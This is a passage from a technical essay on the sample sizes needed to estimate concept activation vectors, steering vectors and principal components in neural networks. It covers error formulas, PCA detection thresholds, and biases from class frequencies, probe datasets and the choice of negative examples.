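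For a difference of means, τ is easy to compute. It is the square root of the sum of two terms, one for each group. Each term is the variance of the dot products between the image's gradient and the group's activations, divided by n₊ for the concept group or n₋ for the other group.

With κ = 1, the smooth vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the data and no prior preference for any value. For a neutral concept, it doesn't settle either. S/τ is then a standard normal variable for every N, so the vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is 0.29, compared with 0.50 for the coin flip. Holding α constant as N grows would make the vote settle at 0.5, but the scores for other concepts would then depend on the arbitrary scale of the activations and gradients.

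### One large sample or several small ones?

The usual remedy for unstable TCAV scores is to split the random examples into s batches, compute a CAV and a score from each, and average the scores. Wenkmann and Garreau defend this practice. When they divided 2,000 random images into more batches, the variance of the average score fell roughly as 1/s. They recommend one large sample for uses of the vector itself, such as steering, and several modest ones for TCAV scores.

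Schnoor and colleagues object to the second half of that advice. With a fixed budget, more batches mean fewer examples in each, so each CAV is noisier and each vote is closer to random. The average score therefore moves toward 0.5 even for concepts that have an effect. They prove that a single CAV trained on the full budget, with κ = 1/√(s − 1), gives the same average score as s batches, with no more variance.

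The table below compares scores for a single image, using their formulas. The weak concept has a true sensitivity of twice τ when the CAV uses the full budget. Each entry is a mean score, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| | Neutral concept | Weak positive concept |
|---|---|---|
| One CAV, hard vote | 0.50 ± 0.50 | 0.98 ± 0.15 |
| Five CAVs, hard votes averaged | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.81 ± 0.17 |
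| One CAV, smooth vote, κ = 1/2 | 0.50 ± 0.18 | 0.81 ± 0.12 |
| One CAV, smooth vote, κ = 1 | 0.50 ± 0.29 | 0.92 ± 0.13 |

Splitting helps a lot with the neutral concept, but for the weak concept it lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.81 and makes it slightly noisier. Lower variance alone does not justify splitting, since a method that always returned 0.5 would have no variance.

Schnoor and colleagues have the better argument here, although their proof assumes that the CAV is normally distributed with known covariance. With few examples, the estimate of τ will also be noisy. Splitting also has limited benefit in Wenkmann and Garreau's setting because every batch uses the same concept examples, so averaging the scores removes none of the error those examples cause.

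Splitting the sample into batches does not improve the estimated vector if the batches are of equal size and share the same concept examples, because the average of their differences of means is exactly the difference of means from the full sample.

### How many pairs of prompts a steering vector needs

Steering vectors for language models usually come from matched pairs, such as one question with two different answers. The difference of means is then the average of the differences within pairs. Its total variance is V₁/n, where V₁ is the total variance of one pair's difference and n is the number of pairs. Subtracting within a pair cancels whatever its two members share, so an estimate from matched pairs can need far fewer examples than one from unmatched groups.

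Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how fast steering vectors settle in Llama 2 7B Chat. It used 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, each with two possible answers. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector at layer 13 from 500 pairs, then compared it with vectors computed from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, using 25 subsets of each size. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity to the reference was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

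The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which inflates these figures. A "subset" of all 500 pairs would have a cosine of exactly 1 with the reference, even if the activations were pure noise. More generally, a subset of n pairs shares part of its error with the reference, and the expected cosine becomes

cos(subset, reference) ≈ √( (|d|² + V₁/500) / (|d|² + V₁/n) )

if no pair appears twice in a subset. With no true difference at all (d = 0), this is √(n/500), or 0.45 for 100 pairs and 0.55 for 150, when independent samples would have a cosine of about zero.

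The inflation is modest for directions as clear as these. Solving the formula for V₁/|d|² shows that an observed cosine of 0.90 at 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.87 with the true direction, and 0.95 at 150 pairs to about 0.93. Directions estimated from two separate samples of 100 pairs would have a cosine of only 0.76 with each other. The subsets also overlap with one another, which makes the spread across the 25 trials too small. A cleaner test would draw the subsets and the reference from separate pairs.

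Directions settled much faster for behaviours that were easier to steer, because the differences between their paired examples varied less in direction. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical pair's difference was about twice as long as the steering vector. For the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, because the differences largely cancelled in the average. The squared length of a single difference averages |d|² + V₁, so a ratio of 2 means V₁/|d|² is about 3, and a ratio of 4 means it is about 15. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction therefore takes about 13 pairs in the first case and about 64 in the second.

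More pairs would probably not have made the steering much more reliable. Braun normally used 250 pairs, which gives a cosine of about 0.97 even when the ratio is 4. Yet steering moved about a third of the test questions away from the intended answer (3% to 50%, depending on the dataset). Braun's explanation is that some behaviours have no single direction that suits every question. The formula supports this, since sampling error at 250 pairs is too small to explain such failures.

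The format of the prompts affected how fast the direction settled even more than the behaviour did. Braun compared seven formats that used different combinations of a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. When the prompts had an instruction but no filled-in answer, directions estimated from just 10 pairs had cosines above 0.95 with the reference direction in most datasets. This is probably because similar instructions recur throughout a dataset and so add much the same difference to every pair.

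But different formats gave different directions for the same behaviour. The cosines between their vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 and were highest among formats that combined a filled-in answer with instructions, worked examples or both. Filling in the answer matters partly because the model has then already answered at the position where Braun recorded the activation, instead of being about to choose. Even so, no format was consistently better for steering, and datasets that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard with the others.

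A vector can settle within 10 pairs and still depend heavily on the wording of the prompts. The error formula covers only the random error from sampling examples from one source. It doesn't measure whether that source, including its negative examples, was a good choice.

### Earlier experiments on dimensions and image counts

Researchers had noticed that wide layers need more examples before anyone worked out these formulas for CAVs. Schrouff and colleagues varied the number of training images per dimension in their network for coloured bars. They scored the explanations by how much more important a concept appeared in a network trained to recognise it than in one for which it was irrelevant. Cutting the number of images per dimension from 30 to 0.1 lowered the score from 45% to 15%.

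The error formula predicts a decline of this kind when all axes are equally noisy, because V then depends only on the number of examples per dimension. In the toy example, with a variance of 1 on every axis and a squared difference of 16, the same change in both groups would lower the cosine with the true direction from 0.998 to 0.67. Schrouff and colleagues partly made up for a shortage of images in larger networks by adding flipped and recoloured copies. These copies can average out irrelevant variation in position and colour, but they can't reduce the error as much as new images would because they aren't independent examples.

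In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on 20, 40, 60 or 80 images per concept in three object detectors and three image classifiers, with 15 runs per setting. The concepts for the detectors were legs, heads and torsos. More images made the CAVs more stable, but 80 were usually only slightly better than 40 or 60, so the researchers recommend at least 40 to 60.

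That advice depends on the size of the vector. A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations, one for each position in the image, and a CAV can either cover the whole grid or use the average over all positions. In the first layer tested in the detector YOLOv5, CAVs from different runs had an average cosine of 0.98 with averaging and only 0.35 without it. In the first ResNet-50 layer, the figures were 0.97 and 0.73. Averaging leaves far fewer numbers to estimate and smooths out noise that varies between positions, but it discards information about where the concept appears. In ResNet-50, the full-size CAVs separated the concepts better at every layer, even though they were less stable.

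If these CAVs behaved like differences of means, raising agreement from 0.35 at 80 images to 0.9 would take about 1,400 images, far more than the recommended 40 to 60. The detectors may need even more. Mikriukov and colleagues assembled the detectors' concept images from only 100 saved image patches per concept, so different runs reused many of the same patches, which probably made agreement between runs higher than it would have been with new patches.

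## How many examples does principal component analysis need?

PCA finds a concept direction only if the concept's variance exceeds a threshold, which rises with the number of dimensions and falls with the number of examples. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions with equal noise on every axis, and one concept direction has four times the variance of the others. PCA then needs about 455 examples to detect the direction and about 8,200 to estimate it with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the true direction. It needs more examples if the next component's variance is close to the concept's, and having few classes can limit accuracy no matter how many examples each class has.

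### The eigengap limits the error

PCA returns the eigenvectors of the sample covariance Σ̂, which differs from the true covariance Σ. The standard limit on the resulting error is the Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970. The usual form of the theorem mixes true and estimated variances. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version that needs only the true ones. For the j-th component,

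sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁)

Here θ is the angle between the estimated component and the true one, ignoring sign. The norm ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is the largest difference between the sample variance and the true variance along any unit vector. The λ's are the true variances in decreasing order, so the denominator is the eigengap. For the first component, this is just the gap between the first and second variances.

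Yu and colleagues show by example that the factor of 2 is necessary. If two axes have true variances of 3 and 1 but sample variances of 1.99 and 2, each sample variance is off by about 1, which is half the gap between the true variances, yet the first component moves to the other axis.

Random errors are rarely so unlucky. In the 800-dimensional toy example, class-centring leaves a variance of 5 along the night-time axis and 1 along every other, an eigengap of 4. High-dimensional theory gives these typical values:

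| Examples | Largest variance error | Davis–Kahan limit on sin θ | Typical sin θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| 8,000 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 80,000 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

With 800 examples the limit is above 1, so it is useless, even though the estimate is only 30 degrees off. In *Davis-Kahan Theorem Under a Moderate Gap Condition*, Tran and Vu (2025) point out that the classical theorem requires a gap about 157 times the error in the matrix to guarantee an error of 0.01. They prove a sharper limit for cases where the leading variances are large but close together. The gap then has to be large only compared with the errors among the leading eigenvectors, which are usually small when the noise is random. Their theorem still requires a gap of at least four times the overall error.

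### Nearly equal components rotate into each other

Suppose the true variances on three axes are 5.1, 4.9 and 1, with no covariance between axes. In a sample of 280 activations, the estimated covariance between the first two axes typically misses zero by √(5.1 × 4.9/280) ≈ 0.3. One sample might therefore give the matrix

[5.1, 0.3, 0; 0.3, 4.9, 0; 0, 0, 1]

with semicolons between the rows. Its first component lies 36 degrees from axis 1, towards axis 2. If the next sample has −0.3 in place of 0.3, its first component lies 36 degrees to the other side. The two estimates have a cosine of only 0.32, although they come from the same population.

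The first two components span the same plane in both samples. Sampling error can tilt that plane towards axis 3, but only by about 2 degrees, because the gap to the third variance is about 4 instead of 0.2. The estimated variances are typically off by about 0.4, twice the true difference between the first two, so a direction that comes first in one sample may come second in the next.

If components have exactly equal true variances, more data cannot recover their individual directions. *Limiting Laws for Divergent Spiked Eigenvalues and Largest Non-spiked Eigenvalue* (2017) proves that the sample eigenvectors approach the subspace that the tied components span.

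It is therefore best to compare subspaces before single components. The overlap of two k-dimensional subspaces, a convenient measure of their similarity, is the average squared cosine of their k principal angles. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and averages k/d for random subspaces in d dimensions (*Keep It CALM*, 2026). For single directions, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between them (*A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference*, 2026).

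Fitted subspaces can easily overlap more than the chance level, k/d. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the chance level was 0.00078 for four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space. Subspaces for a persona, fitted in different domains, overlapped at 657 times the chance level, but subspaces for writing style overlapped even more.

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) reports mean overlaps of 0.69 in Llama 3 8B, 0.40 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.33 in Mistral 7B, against a chance level on the order of 0.0001. It concludes that low-rank subspaces are stable even when individual components rotate. These overlaps are far above chance, but identical subspaces would score 1, so 0.33 is weak evidence of stability.

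### A concept below the threshold is invisible

The Davis–Kahan theorem gives only an upper limit on the error. For a simple model, the error itself has a formula. Let every axis have noise variance 1, let one direction have extra variance t, and let g be the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. As both numbers grow with g fixed, the squared cosine between the first sample component and the true direction tends to

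(1 − g/t²) / (1 + g/t) if t > √g, and 0 otherwise

Statistical physicists derived this result in the 1990s and called it retarded learning. *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, 2005) proved that the largest sample variance has such a threshold for complex Gaussian data. Baik and Silverstein extended this proof to non-Gaussian data. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (Nadler, 2008) gave a simple derivation that also covers the direction. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* credits Johnstone and Lu with the same formula for the angle.

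For 4,096 dimensions and t = 3, the formula gives:

| Examples | g | Cosine with the truth | Agreement of two independent estimates | Cosine of a labelled difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 512 | 8 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 16,384 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The last column assumes a concept with two equally common values. The earlier error formula then gives a squared cosine of 1/(1 + g/t) for the difference of means, and PCA's squared cosine is this value multiplied by 1 − g/t². The reduction comes from having no labels, and it is large near the threshold and negligible with plenty of data.

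The threshold exists because PCA searches every direction for the largest sample variance. With 1,024 examples, some direction of pure noise has a sample variance of about (1 + √g)² = 9, although its true variance is 1. The component that follows the concept has a sample variance of (1 + t)(1 + g/t) = 9.3, just enough to rank first. With 256 examples, the largest sample variance from noise rises to 25, and the first component no longer follows the concept.

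A high variance therefore doesn't show that the first component is real. A clear gap between its variance and the others is better evidence. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) illustrates this with 500 dimensions and 1,000 examples, where the threshold for extra variance is √0.5 ≈ 0.71. An extra variance of 1.5 should produce a sample variance of 3.3, above the noise, which ends at 2.9. An extra variance of 0.5 is below the threshold and produces no separate value.

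Rare concepts need the most examples. If 5% of the pictures show night, rather than 50%, the extra variance falls from 4 to 0.76, and the minimum number of examples in 4,096 dimensions with unit noise rises from 256 to about 7,100.

With finite data the threshold is not sharp, but the estimate can still fail suddenly. Nadler simulated 600 dimensions with t = 4 and added examples gradually. At around 77 examples, the largest noise variance briefly matched the concept's variance, so the cosine dropped sharply before returning to about 0.5.

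If the number of dimensions stays fixed while the number of examples grows, g falls to zero, and so does the threshold. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) restates the threshold for a general noise variance σ² as t > σ²√g and notes that any extra variance eventually exceeds it.

### Real activations break the assumptions

Unequal noise can change the requirement several times over. Nadler gives a more general condition for noise that differs between axes. If ρ is the noise variance of an axis and α the total variance along the concept direction, the concept is detectable when

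g × (average of ρ²/(α − ρ)² over the axes) < 1

In the example above, α is 4 and ρ is always 1, so the condition is g < 9. If a quarter of the axes instead have noise variance 2.5 and the rest have 0.5, the average is still 1 and the concept still has the largest true variance. But the condition becomes g < 1.41, and the minimum rises from 455 examples to about 2,900.

Unequal noise can also reduce the number of examples needed. If only 400 of the 4,096 axes carried noise, g would count just those 400, and about 45 examples would be enough to reach the threshold.

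The formulas also assume independent examples. Tokens from one document share its topic and style, and frames from one video are nearly identical, so 16,384 tokens from 100 documents may contain far less information than 16,384 separate texts. Nadler's derivation also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and does not depend on how much of the concept is present. Real activations might not fit these assumptions, because night-time pictures might vary more than daytime ones, or a few extreme activations might dominate the covariance. The table gives only an order of magnitude, so anyone who relies on a component should measure its stability directly.

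### Sampling classes and sampling examples

Data with classes involve two levels of sampling, because someone chooses the classes and then the examples within each. A centroid estimated from n examples equals the true centroid plus the average of n within-class deviations. The estimated centroids therefore have covariance

B + W/n

where B and W are the between-class and within-class covariances. With few examples per class, within-class directions leak into centroid PCA through the second term.

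Suppose the true class centroids have a variance of 0.5 along some axis, and the within-class variance along it is 1. Suppose also that night-time is equally common in every class and has a within-class variance of 5. With five examples per class, the estimated centroids have a variance of 0.5 + 1/5 = 0.7 along the first axis and 5/5 = 1 along the night-time axis, so PCA ranks night-time higher even though the classes don't differ in it. PCA ranks the first axis higher only with more than eight examples per class.

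In many dimensions, noise alone can look like a class difference. If 200 pictures of cats in 800 dimensions with unit noise are split at random into two groups of 100, the squared distance between the group means averages 800 × 2/100 = 16, so the means lie about 4 units apart. A cut halfway between them sorts about 98% of these pictures into the right group, but only 50% of new ones.

Researchers who study anatomical shape know this problem well. *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics* split 100 females at random into two groups of 50, and PCA on the group means separated them slightly. The separation shrank after the data were reduced to four ordinary principal components. *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis* found similar false differences between groups, which shrank as group size increased.

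*Spiked covariances and principal components analysis in high-dimensional random effects models* (Fan, Johnstone and Sun, 2018) showed that estimating W and subtracting W/n is not a sufficient remedy. The paper simulated 300 pairs of individuals, like twins, with 300 traits each. The pairs truly differed along a single axis, with variance 6. Individuals within a pair differed mainly along a direction 60 degrees from that axis, with variance 29, plus unit noise on every axis.

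The first component of B + W/2 lies 48 degrees from the correct axis. Subtracting W/2 makes the estimated matrix correct on average, but its first component still leaned towards the within-pair direction. Several other components also stood out, although only one component was real. This is probably because PCA finds the largest components, and the sampling error is largest along the within-pair direction.

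Fan and colleagues derive a correction that removes the bias when there are many dimensions and many pairs, though the estimated component remains noisy. *Principal components in linear mixed models with general bulk* (2019) finds the same bias when the noise is less uniform.

The number of classes separately limits how many directions PCA can find from class centroids. After centring, C centroids span at most C − 1 dimensions, however precise each one is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares mathematics problems in eleven languages, so PCA on the language means can return at most ten directions. As an alternative, the paper subtracts each problem's mean activation over all translations from that problem's activations, scales the remainders, and applies PCA to them, which can yield more than ten directions.

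The number of dimensions that centroids occupy also depends partly on which classes are chosen. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) applied PCA to the mean activations for different software tools that a language model can call. Larger sets of tools generally needed more components, and the shape of the curve changed with the tools sampled.

Few classes also limit the accuracy of a direction that the classes only partly share. In the earlier example of overlapping directions, where each class's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with a common axis s, even unlimited examples give the average direction of C classes a cosine with s of only

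0.8 / √(0.64 + 0.36/C)

That is 0.92 for three classes, 0.97 for ten and 0.99 for thirty. With a fixed total number of examples, class-centred PCA therefore usually works better with more classes and fewer examples in each, as long as the centroids remain usable. Centroid PCA needs enough examples per class to keep W/n small.

### A recovery theorem that assumes the concept is isolated

Some researchers apply PCA to only a few dozen examples per concept. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a safety filter for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. For each of 128 concepts, such as knife or gasoline, a language model writes about 40 instructions that mention it. The concept's direction is the first principal component of the resulting activations. The filter weakens harmful concepts when their combined score is too high.

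Wen and colleagues support the method with a theorem. They assume that the average of hhᵀ over a concept's activations h is

λ·aaᵀ + noise

where a is the concept direction and λ its strength. If the noise is bounded and the eigengap does not vanish, then with high probability the sine of the angle between the estimate and a is at most a constant times √(log d / n), for d dimensions and n examples. The proof combines a standard limit on the covariance error with the Davis–Kahan theorem.

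The guarantee depends on the number of dimensions, d, although they conclude that it does not. The formula contains log d, and the assumption of bounded noise can hide a much stronger dependence. Limits of this kind usually require the squared length of an activation to stay below a fixed value, but with unit noise on every axis, it grows in proportion to d. With 40 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the threshold formula then requires an extra variance of about 10 for detection and 440 for a cosine of 0.9. The second figure is about a tenth of the total variance, which only a very prominent concept would reach.

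A bigger problem is the assumption that sampling isolates one concept. Every gasoline instruction mentions gasoline, so the gasoline concept may hardly vary among them. If it contributes the same vector each time, centring removes it, as in the ideal case Im and Li described. PCA then returns whatever varies, such as the action or the place.

The theorem's formula does not subtract the mean, so it keeps the constant contribution of gasoline, but it also keeps everything else that instructions have in common. Suppose all instructions share a mean activation of length 10, and each concept adds 4 units in its own perpendicular direction. The mean vectors for gasoline and bowl then have a cosine of 100/116 = 0.86. Uncentred PCA would return two very similar directions, while Wen and colleagues need different concepts to have clearly different directions.

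Concepts that occur together cause a further error. Nine of the eleven gasoline instructions printed in the paper mention a can or a container. If two concepts always vary together and shift the activations equally along perpendicular directions, PCA converges to the direction halfway between them, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. Adding more instructions of the same kind makes the estimate more stable but no closer to the gasoline direction.

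The experiments suggest that the directions carry information about their concepts. On average, 88% of the ten unseen examples that responded most strongly to a direction matched its concept, compared with 26% for random directions. Weakening only the gasoline direction lowered the rate of unsafe actions on gasoline hazards by 63.5 percentage points and the success rate on similar harmless tasks by 1.7 points. The theorem explains these results only if its assumptions hold.

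Wen and colleagues also varied the number of instructions per concept. The success rate of attacks fell from 9.6% with 10 instructions to 6.0% with 40 and 5.8% with 80. Using more than 40 therefore hardly improves the filter, but two separate sets of 40 might still give different directions.

### How to measure stability

A direct check is to run PCA on independent samples and compare the results:

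1. Split the data into two halves by whole documents, scenes or speakers, so that related examples stay together. To find out whether the result extends to new classes, put different classes in each half as well.
2. Repeat the entire analysis in each half, including the centroids and the choice of how many components to keep.
3. Compute the overlap of the first k components for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the rotating example above, the overlap is 0.10 for k = 1 and nearly 1 for k = 2, which reveals a tie.
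4. Match single components across the halves. Compute the absolute cosine of every pair, then choose the one-to-one matching with the highest total. Apply the same matching to the baseline.
5. Repeat this for samples of 256, 512, 1,024 and so on, up to half the data, with at least 20 random splits at each size. Plot the average agreement and its spread against the sample size.

As with a difference of means, the square root of the agreement between halves estimates the cosine with the true direction. For t = 3 in 4,096 dimensions, the agreement would stay flat at first, then reach 0.24 at 1,024 examples per half and 0.90 at 16,384.

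The Spearman–Brown correction, which predicts the agreement of a full sample from that of its halves, does not work near the threshold. It predicts that an agreement of 0.03 at 512 examples will rise to 0.06 at 1,024, but the formula gives 0.24. For the same reason, the curve for differences of means in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* does not indicate how fast PCA converges.

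The bootstrap is an alternative when data are scarce. It draws new samples of the original size from the data, with replacement, and repeats the analysis on each. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) defines a bootstrap stability score for steering subspaces as 1 minus the average sine of the principal angles between each resampled subspace and a reference. If every angle is 30 degrees, the score is 0.5.

Bootstrap samples reuse the same examples, which inflates agreement. In high dimensions, the mean of a bootstrap sample has a cosine of about 0.71 with the mean of the original sample, even if the data are pure noise. Nadler also warns that when a component is weak, some resamples may return a direction of pure noise. Comparing independent halves of the data is therefore a better way to decide whether a component is real, and the bootstrap is more useful for measuring how much the estimate of a clearly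 real component varies.

Some published checks come close to this procedure. *Structural Inference* (2025) repeated PCA on ten independent draws of 20,000 tokens from each dataset and reported how much the components varied. This is the right design, but the paper applied it to measures of how parts of a small language model respond to changes in the data, rather than to activations.

*MidSteer* (2026) varied the number of prompts used to estimate covariance for Llama 2 7B from 100 to 20,000. Steering results largely stopped changing at about 5,000 prompts. The main experiments still used 50,000, since one covariance estimate can be reused for every concept. Steering results can stop changing before the directions do, because quite different vectors may have similar effects.

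Tang and colleagues found that their concept subspace kept between 60 and 70 dimensions as they changed the number of examples and the prompts. The size of the subspace therefore seems stable, but its directions may not be, because two 65-dimensional subspaces can point in entirely different directions.

*Intention Collapse* (2026) recomputed an effective dimension, the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances, on samples of 25 to 200 items. The differences between its experimental conditions persisted, but the paper warns that small samples bias the measure. For example, if noise is equal in all 4,096 dimensions, the true effective dimension is 4,096, but a sample of 200 gives about 191 and a sample of 25 gives about 25.

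## How does the choice of examples move the direction?

An estimated direction can be wrong because the sample is small or because it is skewed. More examples reduce the error from a small sample, but not the bias from a skewed one, since the new examples are skewed in the same way. If the true difference of means is d and the estimate settles at d + b, then

average squared error = |b|² + V

where V, the random part, falls as 1/n. Repeat agreement measures only the random part, so two large samples with the same bias give almost identical directions that are both wrong.

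### Unequal concept frequencies

So far, half the pictures in every class of the toy example have shown night. Suppose instead that night makes up 90% of the cat pictures, 50% of the dog pictures and 10% of the car pictures. The cat centroid moves to 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 on the night-time axis, the dog centroid stays at 0, and the car centroid moves to −1.6. With unlimited data, the methods from the earlier sections then give these directions:

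| Method | Angle to the night-time axis |
|---|---|
| Centroid PCA, first component | 75° |
| Pooled difference of means | 58° |
| PCA on pooled activations, second component | 16° |
| Class-centred PCA, first component | 0° |
| Difference of means inside each class, then averaged | 0° |

The three centroids lie on one line, tilted about 15 degrees from the class axis towards night-time, and centroid PCA returns that line. One end has mostly night-time cats and the other mostly daytime cars, so someone could easily name the component "night".

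The pooled difference of means picks up class identity as well as night-time. In this example, 60% of the night pictures are cats and only 7% are cars, and the day pictures have the reverse proportions. The night mean is therefore at −3.2 on the class axis and the day mean at +3.2, so the difference is (−6.4, 4), which has a larger component along the class axis than along the night-time axis.

The solution is to compute the difference inside each of the C classes and then average:

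d = (1/C) Σ (mean of the night pictures in class c − mean of the day pictures in class c)

Within each class, the centroids' positions on the class axis cancel, so every class contributes (0, 4). A class with only night pictures or only day pictures can't contribute.

Removing the bias makes the estimate noisier. With 100 pictures of each class in 800 dimensions, the averaged difference has a repeat agreement of 0.41, because it relies on ten daytime cats and ten night-time cars. The pooled difference from the same 300 pictures has a repeat agreement of about 0.84. Yet the averaged difference is closer to the true direction, with a cosine of 0.64 compared with 0.49 for the pooled difference. Weighting each class by n₊n₋/(n₊ + n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are its numbers of night and day pictures, raises the repeat agreement of the averaged difference to 0.46. But this gives dogs 58% of the weight,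 which is a drawback if the classes' directions differ.

Class-centred PCA also reduces the extra variance along the night-time axis from 4 to 2.3, which raises the minimum number of examples needed to detect the axis in 4,096 dimensions from 256 to about 780.

### Why accuracy does not reveal the bias

With a threshold at zero, the pooled direction labels almost every cat "night" and every car "day". It is still right on 89% of new pictures with the same mix, but its accuracy falls to 62% if night is equally common in every class.

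Accuracy on similar data therefore doesn't reliably show whether a sample is good enough. *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60 examples per concept because accuracy levels off at about that number, but it also levels off when the direction is biased.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tried to show how much CAVs depend on features that accompany a concept. For each of 148 concepts, they trained a classifier on ResNet-50 activations from 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then collected 50 images that the classifier had wrongly flagged as containing the concept, and trained a second classifier to separate those from ordinary negatives. Although none of the second classifier's training images contained the concept, it detected the concepts with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first. The two classifiers' vectors for the same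 concept had an average cosine of 0.62, while the vectors for sink and toilet, which often appear together, had a cosine of 0.44.

The experiment shows that a vector fitted without any examples of a concept can still detect it fairly well. The experiment is weaker evidence that the first vector was wrong, because the first classifier selected the examples used to fit the second. In the toy example, even a perfect night-time direction would misclassify some day pictures as night, namely those with a lot of noise along that direction. A second vector fitted to these pictures would recover the same, correct direction.

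### Probe datasets

A probe dataset is the set of labelled images from which someone estimates concept vectors. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, compared two probe datasets, ADE20k with 19,733 images and Pascal with 10,103. For each dataset, they used logistic regression to compute concept activation vectors (CAVs) for the same 32 concepts in the same layer of a ResNet18 scene classifier. The vectors classified well within their own datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087. The cosine was 0.27 for "ceiling", the most similar pair, and −0.01 for "sofa", although both sofa vectors had an AUROC above 0.9. Cosines between random vectors in the layer's 512 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.04.

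The two datasets differ in ways that could bias the vectors. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's tend to show the whole room, so a vector for anything found in bedrooms will also reflect different surroundings in each dataset.

Random error may also have lowered the cosines, but Ramaswamy and colleagues did not report repeat agreement within either dataset, so we can't tell by how much. If random error were the only cause, repeat agreement would have to be about 0.09, which would be surprisingly low for datasets of this size, though the rarest concepts may have had only 60 to 120 training examples. The cosines could also be low because logistic regression estimates a filter, and filters can differ even when the concept directions are identical, as in the earlier example of cats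 and cars with opposite noise correlations. The result therefore shows that CAVs from one dataset may not describe another, but it does not show that the network represents sofas differently in the two. Comparing differences of means, corrected for noise, would test that better.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained only the network's last layer to reproduce its original predictions, using images from one probe dataset. The retrained network matched 75.7% of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20k is somewhat closer to the training data, though neither is very close.

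### Negative examples

The negatives matter as much as the positives, since they determine what the concept is compared with. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a network that detects melanoma. Dermatologists describe features such as vascular structures (visible blood vessels) as regular, irregular or absent. With random images as negatives, the CAVs for such concepts were only 50–65% accurate. When the negatives were images without the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but concepts with opposite meanings now looked alike. The vector for regular vascular structures had a cosine of 0.11 with the vector for irregular ones, and zero or negative cosines with all the others.

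Nicolson and colleagues suspect the shared negatives, and this is easy to see in the additive model. Let p be the shift for having vascular structures at all, and let q be the shift for regularity. Regular structures then differ from "absent" by p + q, and irregular ones by p − q. If p and q are perpendicular, the cosine between the two differences is

(|p|² − |q|²) / (|p|² + |q|²)

which is positive whenever presence matters more than regularity. Anyone who wants the direction for regularity should compare regular with irregular structures, which gives 2q.

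The choice of negatives can also make concepts look opposed. Nicolson and colleagues often saw negative cosines between the vectors for mutually exclusive concepts, such as red and blue, and concluded that the network had encoded them this way, but the choice of negatives could produce the same pattern. Suppose every picture shows one object, which is red, green or blue with equal probability, and the three colours have perpendicular directions r, g and b of equal length. The mean of red pictures minus the mean of all others is then r − (g + b)/2. Its cosine with the vector for blue, computed the same way, is −0.5, even though the network's directions are perpendicular. The effect would be weaker in Nicolson and colleagues' pictures, which contain several objects.

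### Layers and positions

The same examples can also give directions with different meanings at different layers. Let f be the function that turns activations at one layer into activations at a later one. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector v at the first layer and a vector w at the later one consistent if

f(a + v) = f(a) + w for every activation a

They prove that this requires f to be linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with every step of v, which a real network is unlikely to have. Most networks are nonlinear because, for instance, they replace negative numbers with zero at many points. Adding 1 to an input of 2 then raises the output by 1, while adding 1 to an input of −3 changes nothing. So a shift that is the same for all examples at one layer can differ between examples at the next.

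They also found that TCAV scores can vary by layer. In a ResNet-50, CAVs for stripes were more than 96% accurate at every layer they tested. Judging by these scores, however, stripes appeared to make "tiger" more likely near the end of the network but to have no effect at earlier layers. In 14% of cases across 16 concepts and six classes, the direction of the effect in at least a quarter of the layers differed from that in the rest. They therefore recommend computing CAVs at several layers.

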